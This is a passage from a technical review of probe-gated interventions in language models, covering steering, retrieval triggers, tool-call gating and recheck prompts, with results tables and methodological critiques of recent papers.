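| Model | TruthfulQA, no edit | TruthfulQA, always edited | TruthfulQA, gated | MMLU, no edit | MMLU, always edited | MMLU, gated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 28.7 | 65.2 | 61.8 | 65.9 | 57.5 | 66.6 |
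| Qwen2.5-14B | 39.8 | 71.5 | 67.9 | 80.9 | 74.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0 | 82.1 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 76.2 | 84.2 |

On Llama-3-8B, the gate kept 91 per cent of the improvement on TruthfulQA and lost nothing on MMLU. A random gate would have to edit 91 per cent of inputs to match it on TruthfulQA, and would lose about 7.6 points on MMLU.

The gate may partly be separating one style of question from another, because Yu and colleagues set its threshold on a mixture of questions from the target task and from a general exam. To test this, they ran it on GSM8K, which differs a lot from the calibration questions, without resetting the threshold. Accuracy fell from 77.4 to 74.5 per cent with a loose threshold and stayed at 77.4 with a stricter one. This is reassuring, but a better test would mix questions of the same style, some that need the edit and some that don't.

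The system's time to first token also rose from 22 to 44 milliseconds, about the same as for a comparable trained edit without a gate.

### Training the gate on the steered output

A probe's score indicates how likely a problem is, which may be a poor guide to how strongly to steer. Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, train the strength directly. They set

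α(h) = w·h + b

which is a linear probe without the sigmoid. Instead of fitting w and b to labels, they adjust them until the steered model gives high probabilities to example answers that have the wanted qualities. Left to itself, this training can shrink the strength to almost nothing, so they add a penalty that pulls it towards the best constant value.

The method was tested on nine models, which had to answer in a particular language and also show a quality such as formality or humour. The score combines success at both tasks with the relevance of the answer.

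| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Constant steering | 49.6 |
| Gates trained separately | 64.8 |
| Instructions in the prompt | 72.4 |
| Gates trained together | 82.5 |

Gates trained separately work less well when used together because each one reads activations that the other has already changed. Training them together fixes most of this problem. On two Llama models, the average score on four tests of general knowledge and reasoning was 70.7 per cent without steering, 41.6 per cent with constant steering and 63.9 per cent with jointly trained gates.

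Some of the advantage over constant steering probably comes from the extra training, since constant steering is tuned only by searching for the best strength. The instructions in the prompt are also a strong baseline, since they beat both constant steering and separately trained gates without needing access to activations.

### A temporary intervention in medical answers

A gate can also switch an intervention on for a short stretch of text, whereas the gates described so far decide how to treat a whole prompt or a single token. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes probes for 29 open models that return scores at every token for harmful intent in the request, unsafe content in the answer and invented content. In an extension called SingProbe-Med, a signal of medical risk causes the software to change how the model chooses each next token for a limited span, after which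 normal generation resumes.

Suppose a parent asks how to treat a child's fever. The model begins with advice about rest and fluids, so the risk score stays low and the software does nothing. When the model starts a sentence about doses, the score passes the threshold and the software alters the decoding for a window of, say, 40 tokens. The model then finishes normally, with advice on when to see a doctor. The altered sentence can still influence this last part because it stays in the model's input.

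Closing the window limits the damage from false alarms. In the earlier example, a probe wrongly flags one token in a thousand in a harmless answer of 500 tokens. If each false alarm triggered an intervention that lasted until the end of the answer, about 21 per cent of the text would be affected on average. With a 40-token window, the figure would be about 4 per cent. But a window can close while the model is still on the risky subject, so the probe has to be able to open it again.

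A gate like this needs a probe that can detect where in the answer the risk begins, but most training data labels only whole answers. A probe trained to score every token of an unsafe answer as risky would also flag the harmless opening. Ant Group therefore weights each token in training by the probe's current risk score for it. In an unsafe answer, most of the weight then falls on the tokens that look risky. In a safe answer, the probe's false alarms get the most weight, and training corrects them. The scores are mostly noise at first, so the weights start equal and become uneven only as the scores spread out. Running the probe adds less than 0.5 per cent to the cost of serving the model.

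Even a well-trained probe may fire only after the model has started to go wrong. Cheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Steering When Necessary* that it is often too late to start steering at that point. Their software backtracks, and the model rewrites the most recent tokens with steering switched on. In a chat service, this requires a short delay before the user sees the text.

### Steering towards correct answers

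Most of the successes so far involve tone, language or subject. Getting a model to replace a wrong fact with the right one is harder. An early attempt is *FACTCHECKMATE* (Alnuhait, Kirtane and colleagues, 2024), in which a small neural network reads the model's activations on a question and predicts whether the answer will be correct. It was right more than 70 per cent of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. If it puts the chance of a correct answer at 30 per cent or less, a second network edits the activation of the question's last token:

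h ← h + f(h)

The second network f learns from questions the model got wrong. Its training target is the activation the model has after reading the question followed by the correct answer.

Alnuhait and colleagues report that the edited models' outputs were 34.4 per cent more factual. GPT-4o compared answers with and without the edit, and the edited answers' win rate was 34.4 percentage points higher on average. This doesn't measure accuracy, because an answer can win without being correct. In the paper's example, the correct answer is "May 2024", and "May" should count as better than "2025". The main experiments don't include a version that applies the edit to every question, so the improvement could come entirely from the edit rather than from using a probe to decide when to apply it.

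In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) asked seven models 500 trivia questions, trained probes to detect wrong answers, and steered along the difference between the average activations for right and wrong answers. They tried three strengths in each direction. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any model.

They also compared the probes with the models' confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities of the tokens in the answer.

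| Model | Correct answers | AUROC, probe | AUROC, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (117M parameters) | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL (1.5B) | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 |

Confidence did better than the probes in five of the seven models, by up to 0.101 AUROC. The comparison slightly favours the probes, since each probe's figure is the best from five positions in the text. A probe can be used before the model has produced an answer, when there is no confidence to measure, but its AUROC at that point was only 0.630 on Qwen2.5-7B, which is too low for an action with serious side effects.

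Steering made no corrections in Roy and colleagues' experiment, so a gate could not help, but they tested only a narrow kind of steering. They edited one layer at one position, just before the answer. They also made no corrections when they repeated the test at the final layer, but they didn't try steering several layers or every token. The models were small and mostly old, and only one had been trained to follow instructions.

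The exact zero is also a little odd, because it held even when the models chose their words partly at random. A model that can answer most of the questions would probably get a few of its wrong answers right by luck on a second try. It would help to know how often the steering changed the answers at all.

Other researchers have seen steering fail. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites work by Braun and colleagues on concepts that steering couldn't change at any layer. It also cites Zur and colleagues, who found that steering fails once a model has committed to a line of reasoning, even if its activations still show uncertainty.

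Steering works much better on other errors. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), steering two late layers of Mistral-Small-24B reversed 46 of 80 sign errors in determinant calculations, while a control edit had almost no effect. Steering can also make a model admit ignorance more often. When *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (2026) tested a published steering method on 400 questions, the number the model declined to answer rose from 132 to 316.

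The most likely explanation is that steering selects among answers the model could plausibly have given anyway. Shafran and Geva found that as long as the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 per cent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already in the top 2.5 per cent. A plus or minus sign and the start of "I don't know" are nearly always among those tokens. The name of an obscure composer may not be, and steering can't supply a name the model never learned. When the model lacks a fact, looking up a document is more promising than steering.

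### Why a good detector can be a poor steering direction

Part of the problem is how probes are trained. Suppose one coordinate of an activation equals toxicity plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. Subtracting the second from the first recovers the toxicity exactly, so the best linear probe gives them weights of 1 and −1. But steering along that direction changes the second coordinate as much as the first, even though the second has nothing to do with toxicity. Steering along the difference between the mean activations for toxic and harmless text avoids this mistake, because the second coordinate has the same mean in both.

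Real activations show a similar pattern. Shafran and Geva found that a step along a difference-of-means direction affected the output 26 per cent more than an equal step along a linear probe's direction. To explain when steering works, they split its effect into three factors. Let r mark the tokens that express a concept, and let Jv be the change in the model's output scores caused by a small step along v. Then

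change in the concept's probability ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

where σ is the standard deviation and corr the correlation across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's current probability. The first factor is large if the step changes the output scores much at all. The second is large if the concept's tokens already have a moderate share of the probability. The third is positive if the step favours those tokens over others.

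Training a probe to classify does nothing to make any of these factors large. In tests with difference-of-means directions, a low first factor cut the effect of steering by 84 per cent and a low second factor by 95 per cent. A low third factor could reverse the effect, so that steering towards a concept made it less likely.

The factors also change from one text to another. For most of the models, the best directions for promoting the same concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. A single fixed vector can therefore work well on one prompt and badly on another.

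The effect of steering also depends on the position in the text where it is applied. In one example, the prompt says that box A is blue and box B is green, then asks for the colour of box A. Steering towards "green" at the earlier word "green" had an estimated effect 3.2 times as large as steering at the end of the prompt. This is one reason to be cautious about drawing conclusions from a failure at a single position.

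An operator can avoid some of these problems by using one direction to detect and another to steer, as CAST and DSAS do. An operator who uses the same direction for both can confine the probe to directions that affect the output, as Shafran and Geva suggest. This makes detection a little less accurate but improves steering.

### Steering without a probe

*Probe-Free Low-Rank Activation Intervention* (Jiang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) drops the probe and trains the edit to adjust itself. Its method, FLORAIN, models desirable content as a region in activation space and trains a small nonlinear function to move activations towards the nearest point of that region. The function edits the outputs of all the attention heads in one layer, and the size and direction of the edit depend on the input. An activation already inside the region should need little change, so the function can act as a gate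 without a separate classifier. In tests on several models, FLORAIN made answers more truthful than several other steering methods did.

Without the probe, its mistakes can no longer switch the edit on or off. But the edit then runs on every input, so the function must have learned to leave harmless inputs nearly unchanged. The operator also loses the probe's score, which could be used to set a threshold, count false alarms or trigger a response other than steering.

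## Experiments in which a probe triggers retrieval, a tool call or a question

When a model lacks a fact, software can search a collection such as Wikipedia and add the best-matching passages to the model's input, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search takes time, the passages make the input longer, and irrelevant passages can turn a right answer into a wrong one. A retrieval gate is meant to avoid these problems by triggering a search for only some questions.

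### When retrieval makes answers worse

*Adaptive Retrieval without Self-Knowledge?* (Moskvoretskii, Lysyuk and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B on six sets of 500 questions. Retrieving Wikipedia passages for every question raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 28.6 to 41.0 per cent, but lowered it on TriviaQA from 63.6 to 61.0 per cent. The model could already answer most of the TriviaQA questions without retrieval, so the passages could correct fewer wrong answers and were more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one.

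These totals don't show how many answers change. In *Probing-RAG*, Baek, Chang and colleagues (2024) took the questions that a small model, Gemma-2B, answered correctly on its own and checked how many it still got right after one search. On TriviaQA, retrieval made 18 per cent of the right answers wrong. Overall accuracy fell from 45.4 to 38.8 per cent, which implies that retrieval corrected only about 3 per cent of the wrong answers. By the break-even rule d/(r+d), a search was worthwhile only if the model had at least an 86 per cent chance of being wrong. On HotpotQA, retrieval made 26 per cent of the right answers wrong and corrected about 10 per cent of the wrong ones, so the break-even point was 71 per cent. A stronger model or a better search engine would probably lower both break-even points.

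As with other interventions, the probe should ideally predict whether retrieval will help rather than whether the answer is wrong, because a search can supply a missing date but can't fix a faulty inference.

### Probing-RAG

Baek and colleagues' system predicts whether the model's current answer is right. They prepared its training data in three steps:

1. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer to each question twice, once without documents and once with retrieved passages.
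2. At every second layer from the 6th of 18, the researchers averaged the activations over the reasoning and the answer.
3. They labelled each example by whether that answer was correct. A right answer meant "stop", and a wrong one meant "retrieve".

The probes, one small neural network for each chosen layer, were trained on the resulting 26,060 examples, half of them right and half wrong. In use, the model first answers without documents. The software then adds up the probes' scores for retrieving and, separately, for stopping. If the total for retrieving plus an adjustable margin is higher than the total for stopping, the software searches with the question and the draft answer as the query, and the model answers again. This repeats until that condition no longer holds or the system reaches a limit.

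Training on answers written with documents lets the probes judge whether a second search is needed. But the labels don't record whether the first search helped. If the model was wrong both with and without documents, both examples are labelled "retrieve", even though the search didn't help. The researchers had both answers to each question, so they could have labelled each search by whether it improved the answer.

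The table gives averages over five sets of questions. The number of searches is for Gemma-2B.

| Method | Accuracy, Gemma-2B | Accuracy, Mistral-7B | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieving | 29.2% | 24.4% | 0 |
| Retrieving once for every question | 27.4% | 32.4% | 1 |
| Probing-RAG | 35.8% | 34.7% | 0.80 |

Probing-RAG skipped retrieval for 57 per cent of questions but searched more than once for 22 per cent, so it made only a fifth fewer searches than retrieving once for every question would. It also writes a new answer after each search, so it generates about 1.8 answers per question instead of one. Where generating text takes more compute than searching, always retrieving once would probably use less compute overall.

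Good timing can't explain all of Probing-RAG's gain in accuracy. Baek and colleagues' figures imply that choosing perfectly between no search and one ordinary search would have given Gemma-2B an average accuracy of about 33.3 per cent, and Probing-RAG scored higher. The rest of the gain may come from repeated searches or better queries, for example. Running the same searches with a random gate in place of the probes would show how much the probes contribute.

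### FLARE and CtrlA

FLARE, an older system, needs only the model's output probabilities. In *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023) had a GPT-3.5 model draft its next sentence. If any token in the draft had a probability below a threshold, the software searched for documents, using either the draft without its least certain words or questions about those words. The model then rewrote the sentence using the retrieved documents.

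On 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require two linked facts, FLARE got 51.0 per cent of answers exactly right. The model got 28.2 per cent without retrieval and 39.4 per cent with one search at the start. Most of this improvement came from the choice of query. Searching before every sentence scored 48.8 per cent with the complete draft of that sentence as the query, and 39.0 per cent with the previous sentence. The trigger that decides when to search mattered more on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions about everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell once FLARE retrieved for more than half of the sentences.

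*CTRLA* (2024) uses a model's activations to decide when to retrieve documents. Liu, Zhang and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the same statements twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be a confident person and once after an instruction to pretend to be an unconfident person. At each layer, they took the main direction along which the activations differed between the two instructions. A token's confidence score is the dot product of its activation with this direction, averaged over layers and rescaled. The software retrieves documents if any token that adds new information scores below a threshold.

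Liu and colleagues argue that both high and low output probabilities can mislead. For example, a model may give the answer "I don't know" a probability near 1 even though a search would help.

CtrlA answered 76.4 per cent of TriviaQA questions correctly, against 62.7 per cent with one search and 53.8 per cent with none. But it also steers the model towards honesty and rewrites the search queries, so the trigger accounts for only part of the gain. On PopQA, which asks about many obscure subjects, turning off the honesty steering lowered accuracy from 61.8 to 58.5 per cent. The confidence direction was tested directly on only 100 questions, and it correctly classified 47 of the 50 answerable ones and 42 of the 50 unanswerable ones. Unanswerable questions are also a poor substitute for questions that need a search, because an unanswerable question may have no answer in any document.

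### Probes compared with simple uncertainty measures

All three systems are now mostly of historical interest. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) describes a shift from retrieving at fixed points, to using triggers like these, to training models with reinforcement learning to decide when and what to search. For an operator who still wants a separate trigger, the main question is whether reading activations works better than measuring uncertainty in the output.

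An uncertainty gate can be very simple. The one in *Retrieval as a Decision* (2025) has the model write a short draft without documents and averages the entropy over its tokens:

H = −Σ p·log p

Here p runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Entropy is high when the probability is spread over many tokens, and the software retrieves if the average is above a threshold. Like a low token probability, high entropy may only mean that the model could phrase the same thing in several ways. Semantic entropy avoids much of this problem but takes 5 to 10 times as much computation, according to *Predictive Prefetching for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). The predictions of probes trained to estimate semantic entropy have a correlation of 0.82 with the real measure, and the probes add less than a millisecond per token.

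Moskvoretskii and colleagues compared 35 retrieval methods, including SeaKR, which measures uncertainty from internal states. The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether the model could answer without retrieval. Answering the questions in the last three sets requires combining several facts.

| Questions | SeaKR | Mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| SQuAD | 0.77 | 0.74 |
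| Natural Questions | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| MuSiQue | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 0.37 | 0.68 |

SeaKR was slightly better on simple questions and much worse on complex ones. It also ran the model 10 to 15 times per question, so it lacks a probe's main advantage, which is adding little computation. Entropy gates needed two runs or fewer. On TriviaQA, a gate based on the highest token entropy retrieved for 22 per cent of questions and reached 65.0 per cent accuracy, compared with about 63.0 per cent expected from retrieving equally often at random. On HotpotQA, the same gate retrieved for 99 per cent of questions, which is almost the same as always retrieving.

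Trained probes do better in Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning*. Their probe, PULSE, checks each reasoning step for factual errors. It averages the activations over the step's tokens and measures how far, and through what angle, the average moves from each layer to the next:

distance(ℓ) = ‖h(ℓ+1) − h(ℓ)‖ / ‖h(end) − h(start)‖

angle(ℓ) = angle between h(ℓ) and h(ℓ+1) / angle between h(start) and h(end)

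Here start and end are the first and last layers used. Activations tended to move more erratically during faulty steps. A small neural network learned to recognise this pattern from 4,348 steps labelled by a GPT model and partly checked by two graduate students. The table compares this network with entropy and ReProbe, an earlier probe that reads the activations themselves. The biology questions are unlike the training data.

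| Detector | Qwen2.5-7B, medicine | Qwen2.5-7B, biology | Llama-3.1-8B, medicine | Llama-3.1-8B, biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 0.626 | 0.470 | 0.545 | 0.592 |
| ReProbe | 0.735 | 0.679 | 0.743 | 0.741 |
| PULSE | 0.739 | 0.727 | 0.753 | 0.793 |

These results don't really conflict with Moskvoretskii and colleagues', because PULSE and ReProbe learned from thousands of labelled steps, and the two studies used different kinds of question and defined errors differently. An operator with labelled examples should probably train a probe, and one without them can start with entropy. Zhao and colleagues didn't test entropy as the trigger in their retrieval system, so the size of the probes' advantage over entropy in live use is uncertain. In that system, ReProbe scored 77.3 per cent on medical exam questions with Qwen, with 2.41 retrievals per question, while PULSE scored 77.0 per cent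 with 2.05.

A system also can't tell from a single uncertainty score what kind of help the model needs. Dey, Ounis and McDonald (2026), in *Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering*, contrast two questions about football. A model's training data may contain almost nothing about the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, so the model needs a search. The data probably contains several names for Chelsea's head coach, and more reasoning might be enough to pick the latest. They propose one probe to predict how often a fact appears in the training data and another to predict how much its versions conflict. They report gains of 5.9 per cent over never retrieving and 3.3 per cent over always retrieving, but these come from a semantic-entropy gate, so the two probes remain untested. *QuCo-RAG* (2025) looks up how often facts appear in the training data directly,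 which is more transparent but requires access to that data or a good substitute.

### Retrievals saved and errors missed

*Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) found on two question sets that raising an uncertainty threshold lets more questions skip retrieval but lowers accuracy on those questions. Zhao and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B help quantify this trade-off. On 300 medical exam questions, 539 of the model's 1,483 reasoning steps contained a factual error. At a threshold of 0.5, PULSE caught 86 per cent of these errors, and half of all the steps it flagged were faulty.

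| | Retrieving at every step | PULSE gate | Random gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrievals | 1,483 | 919 | 919 |
| Faulty steps caught | 539 | 462 | 334 |
| Faulty steps missed | 0 | 77 | 205 |

The gate would save 564 retrievals and miss 77 errors, or about seven retrievals saved per missed error.

In live use, a missed error doesn't always make the answer wrong, and documents fetched for one step can help with later ones. Never retrieving left 129 of the 300 answers wrong. Retrieving at every step left 44 wrong and took about 1,518 retrievals, while the more accurate version of the PULSE gate left 55 wrong and took 825. Compared with retrieving at every step, the gate saved about 63 retrievals for each additional wrong answer. The gate is the better choice if preventing one wrong answer is worth fewer than 63 extra retrievals, which is unlikely in medicine but plausible for a trivia app.

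On two of the other three tests with Qwen, the gate retrieved less often than constant retrieval and was also more accurate. Averaged over all four tests, it made 46 per cent fewer retrievals with Qwen and 72 per cent fewer with Llama, and accuracy stayed within about a point. However, the retrieved text came from collections of factual statements that GPT-5.1 had written in advance for each test. Both the gate and constant retrieval would probably help less with real searches, which return more irrelevant text.

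### Tool calls that a model needs but doesn't make

Agents usually decide for themselves when to call a tool such as a search engine or a calculator. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared these decisions with what each model could do without tools. They used a strict standard, counting a tool as necessary if the model failed even once in ten attempts without it.

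Across four models, the decision whether to call a tool was wrong for 26.5 to 54.0 per cent of 4,000 arithmetic problems and 30.8 to 41.8 per cent of TruthfulQA questions, counting both needless and missing calls. On arithmetic, Llama-3.1-8B failed to call the calculator in 74 per cent of the cases where it needed one. Qwen3-8B mostly made the opposite error, calling the calculator needlessly on 38.2 per cent of all problems and missing a needed call on only 3.5 per cent.

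The researchers trained one linear probe to predict whether a tool was necessary and another to predict whether the model would call it. Both worked well on arithmetic, but necessity was harder to predict on TruthfulQA. In most of the mismatched cases, the necessity probe was right and the model's action was wrong. Cheng and colleagues call this a gap between knowing and doing. However, the probe may partly detect how long or complicated a sum looks, which would predict failure even if the model had no estimate of its own ability. Asking the models directly whether they needed a tool gave much poorer predictions, and Llama-3.1-8B answered "no" for every TruthfulQA question.

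They then used the necessity probe to control tool calls. If the probe predicted that a tool was necessary, the software forced the model to begin a tool call. Otherwise, the software blocked one. The table gives the share of wrong decisions on held-out questions, except that the column for never calling is calculated from the full datasets.

| Model and task | Model decides | Never calling | Probe decides |
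|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, arithmetic | 41.6% | 14.4% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, TruthfulQA | 30.5% | 26.3% | 19.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, arithmetic | 37.8% | 40.6% | 14.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 28.7% | 27.9% | 15.9% |

The probe beat both alternatives every time, but removing the calculator would have achieved most of the improvement for Qwen3-8B on arithmetic. Removing it would be a bad idea in practice, because a missing calculation may produce a wrong answer, which is worse than wasting a moment on a needless one. This measure counts the two errors equally. Cheng and colleagues don't report how the changed decisions affected the accuracy of the answers.

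In a separate experiment, they steered each model along the action probe's direction, towards a call where one was missing and away from a call where it was unnecessary. With Llama-3.1-8B, steering corrected at least 98 per cent of each kind of error on both tasks. With Qwen3-8B, it corrected between 94.5 and 100 per cent, except for missing searches on TruthfulQA, where it corrected 66.2 per cent.

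Steering works much better here than it did for wrong facts, probably because the token that begins a tool call is nearly always a plausible next token. But the researchers tried several steering strengths and steered only cases they already knew to be wrong, whereas a deployed gate would have to rely on the necessity probe to choose the cases. Forcing or blocking the tool-call token is also simpler than steering and doesn't require choosing a strength.

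### Asking a teacher for help

In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a "student" model solving a maths problem pauses and writes several possible questions for a "teacher" model. A probe reads the student's activations before and after each question and predicts the chance that the student will reach the right answer. If the lowest prediction is 0.6 or less, the software sends the teacher the question with the highest prediction, and the student uses the reply to rewrite its current step.

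The fixed version runs this check every five steps. The adaptive version can stop early, and it runs the check only when a separate model, trained to grade mathematical reasoning, gives the current step a low score. Both versions use the probe, so the comparison mainly tests the schedule. The table shows results with the models' extended thinking mode turned off. MATH500 contains competition problems, and AIME 2024 contains 30 harder ones.

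| Model and test | Accuracy: no questions / fixed / adaptive | Questions per problem: fixed / adaptive | Tokens: no questions / fixed / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 90.6 / 92.6 / 93.1% | 0.0 / 0.0 | 270 / 1,374 / 296 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH500 | 86.6 / 86.0 / 85.6% | 1.0 / 0.2 | 698 / 4,885 / 1,104 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 36.7 / 28.6 / 30.0% | 2.3 / 1.0 | 1,271 / 20,523 / 5,317 |
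| Qwen3-14B, MATH500 | 88.5 / 87.8 / 89.1% | 3.9 / 0.2 | 840 / 4,058 / 979 |
| Qwen3-14B, AIME 2024 | 43.3 / 40.0 / 36.7% | 3.1 / 0.9 | 4,324 / 17,730 / 3,915 |

The adaptive version asked far fewer questions and used about a fifth to a quarter of the tokens, with similar accuracy. Neither version was clearly more accurate than asking no questions. The differences on AIME are well within the margin of error, and the 2.5-point gain on GSM8K is a little suspicious. The average number of questions per problem there rounds to 0.0, which means the student asked fewer than one question per 20 problems. Questions could therefore explain the gain only if they turned a wrong answer into a right one on at least half of the problems where the student asked one.

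The main problem was the intervention. In 51.4 per cent of the cases in which the adaptive gate fired, the student would otherwise have got the problem wrong. Asking raised the chance of a right answer by an average of 7.4 percentage points in those cases and lowered it by 7.4 points in the others, so the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Even a gate with 80 per cent precision would raise overall accuracy by only about 0.6 points if it fired equally often, on 14 per cent of problems.

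In most of these tests the teacher was the same model as the student, so it had no additional knowledge. In a rough classification of its replies on MATH500, only 3 to 6 per cent corrected the student, while 22 to 25 per cent confirmed what the student had written. Using Qwen3-14B to teach Qwen3-1.7B helped slightly on the adaptive schedule, but on the fixed schedule it did worse than letting the small model answer its own questions.

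## Experiments in which a probe inserts a warning or a request to recheck

A probe can also trigger a message that gives the model no new facts, such as an instruction to check the last step or to consider whether a request is harmful. The software inserts the message into the model's context after the user's request, between two steps, or in the middle of the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. The software doesn't edit the weights or activations, so the message affects the output only as any other text in the context would. This intervention takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but whether it works depends on how the model responds.

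The software can also show the alert to a person. This can't make the model's answer worse, but it helps only if the person can check the problem. The experiments below all give the model the message or a corrected step.

### Detecting an error without predicting a wrong answer

In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) wrote 500 arithmetic problems of two to four steps, in which each step uses the previous result. From these they made 1,400 chains, 500 clean and 900 with an error planted in one step. There were five kinds of error, such as adding 1 to the result, multiplying it by ten or giving it in the wrong unit, and the later steps carried the wrong value forward. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, one of them both with and without extended reasoning, which gives five sets of results.

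A linear probe separated chains with an error from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98 in all five. It scored above 0.91 on kinds of error it had not been trained on, while the best measure of uncertainty in the output reached 0.57 to 0.69. But when Goel and colleagues used the same probe to predict which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer, its AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.53, which is no better than guessing.

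The probe gives nearly every chain with an error a high score, so the score can't separate harmful errors from harmless ones. A probe trained on final outcomes might do better. The failure figures also rest on few cases, because an error counted as harmful only if the model solved the clean version of the problem. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-4B solved 29.1 per cent of the clean versions (25 of 86), so there were at most 25 harmful errors. Each AUROC could easily be off by 0.1, but all five are so close to 0.5 that a strong relationship is unlikely.

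Other models also recover from errors without mentioning them. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an experiment that planted an error in models' reasoning on school maths problems. R1-family models gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 per cent of cases even though the error remained in their reasoning, and they explicitly corrected it in fewer than 6 per cent. A gate that fired on every real error would often interrupt a model that was about to get the answer right.

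### Rechecking, regenerating and sampling again

Goel and colleagues tried three responses when the probe fired:

- inserting a fixed instruction to recheck;
- discarding the previous step and having the model write it again;
- sampling four versions of the current step and keeping the one with the lowest probe score.

The table gives the totals for Qwen2.5-3B on 65 chains, all of which contained an error.

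| Response | Rescued | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck instruction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerating the previous step | 21 | 16 | 5 |
| Sampling four versions | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Goel and colleagues write in their abstract that the recheck instruction made right answers wrong about as often as it corrected wrong ones. On this model, the two rates match only because both are zero for every kind of error. The instruction was the only one of the three responses that relied on the model to act on a warning, and it changed no results.

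Goel and colleagues prefer sampling because it breaks so few answers. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rescued four and broke none. This is weak evidence, because four changes would all be rescues one time in 16 if rescues and breaks were equally likely. Sampling also used roughly ten times as much compute. On Qwen2.5-3B, regenerating the step had a slightly larger net gain than sampling and needed only one extra generation each time the probe fired, although that gain could also be due to chance. Regenerating did best on wrong units (seven rescued, one broken) and worst on mistaken percentages (two rescued, four broken). Goel and colleagues suggest choosing the response by the kind of error, but they don't yet have a classifier to identify it, and they have only 9 to 16 chains for each kind.

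These results are more informative about the responses than about the gate. The test set contained only chains with errors, and the probe fired on 96 to 100 per cent of them, so the gate was almost the same as always intervening. Most of the models solved only 23 to 31 per cent of the clean problems, and Goel and colleagues report that a planted error lowered this by just 4 to 8 percentage points, so even a perfect repair would have corrected few answers.

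Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied mistakes that the models made themselves. On 200 maths problems, their probe for Qwen2.5-3B separated right from wrong solutions with an AUROC of 0.953, compared with 0.674 for the model's stated confidence. But asking the model to revise its solutions lowered accuracy from 60 to 57 per cent. Requesting revisions only for wrong solutions, as a perfect detector would allow, raised it from 60 to 61 per cent. For a model with 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 70 to 67 per cent with the ordinary revision requests and rose from 70 to 71 per cent with the perfect detector.

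Yuan and colleagues say in their text that the probe triggered the harmful revisions, but they label these revisions "Always retry" in the results. If the label is right and every answer was revised, the break-even rule from earlier explains the numbers. The perfect detector's one-point gain means that revision corrected about 1 of the 40 wrong answers in every 100, so r is 2.5 per cent. Since accuracy fell by three points overall, revision must also have made about 4 of the 60 right answers wrong, so d is 6.7 per cent. The break-even precision, d/(r+d), is then about 73 per cent. A good probe might well reach that precision, but it could raise accuracy by at most one point.

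Using the probe to choose among solutions worked little better. With 12 solutions to each problem, the probe's choice was right 62 per cent of the time for the smaller model, compared with 56 per cent for a random choice and 75 per cent for a majority vote. A perfect choice would have been right 88 per cent of the time, since at least one of the 12 solutions was right for that share of problems.

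This can happen despite the probe's AUROC of 0.953 because that figure compares solutions to different problems, so it partly reflects how well the probe recognises hard problems. On 18 problems with both right and wrong solutions, the average scores of the two groups differed by 0.55 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, that gap would correspond to an AUROC of only about 0.65. AUROC measured within problems is a better test of a probe meant to pick among samples.

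### Guidance for agents that loop or drift

An agent working on a long task may start repeating itself or wander off the subject. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, trained a probe to detect this in Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model. When the probe's score passed 0.55, the software silently added guidance to the agent's context. In a second version, the model judged its own recent steps and wrote the guidance, which took about 11 per cent of the running time, while the probe took no measurable time.

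The experiment used six tasks, each run three times under each of three conditions: no guidance, guidance triggered by the model's own judgement, and guidance triggered by the probe. This made 54 runs of six steps each. The same model scored the quality of the work. The table gives the change in quality compared with no guidance, in standard deviations.

| Task | Triggered by the model's judgement | Triggered by the probe |
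|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Nature of consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Designing a startup | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Choosing a database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | +0.77 | +0.73 |

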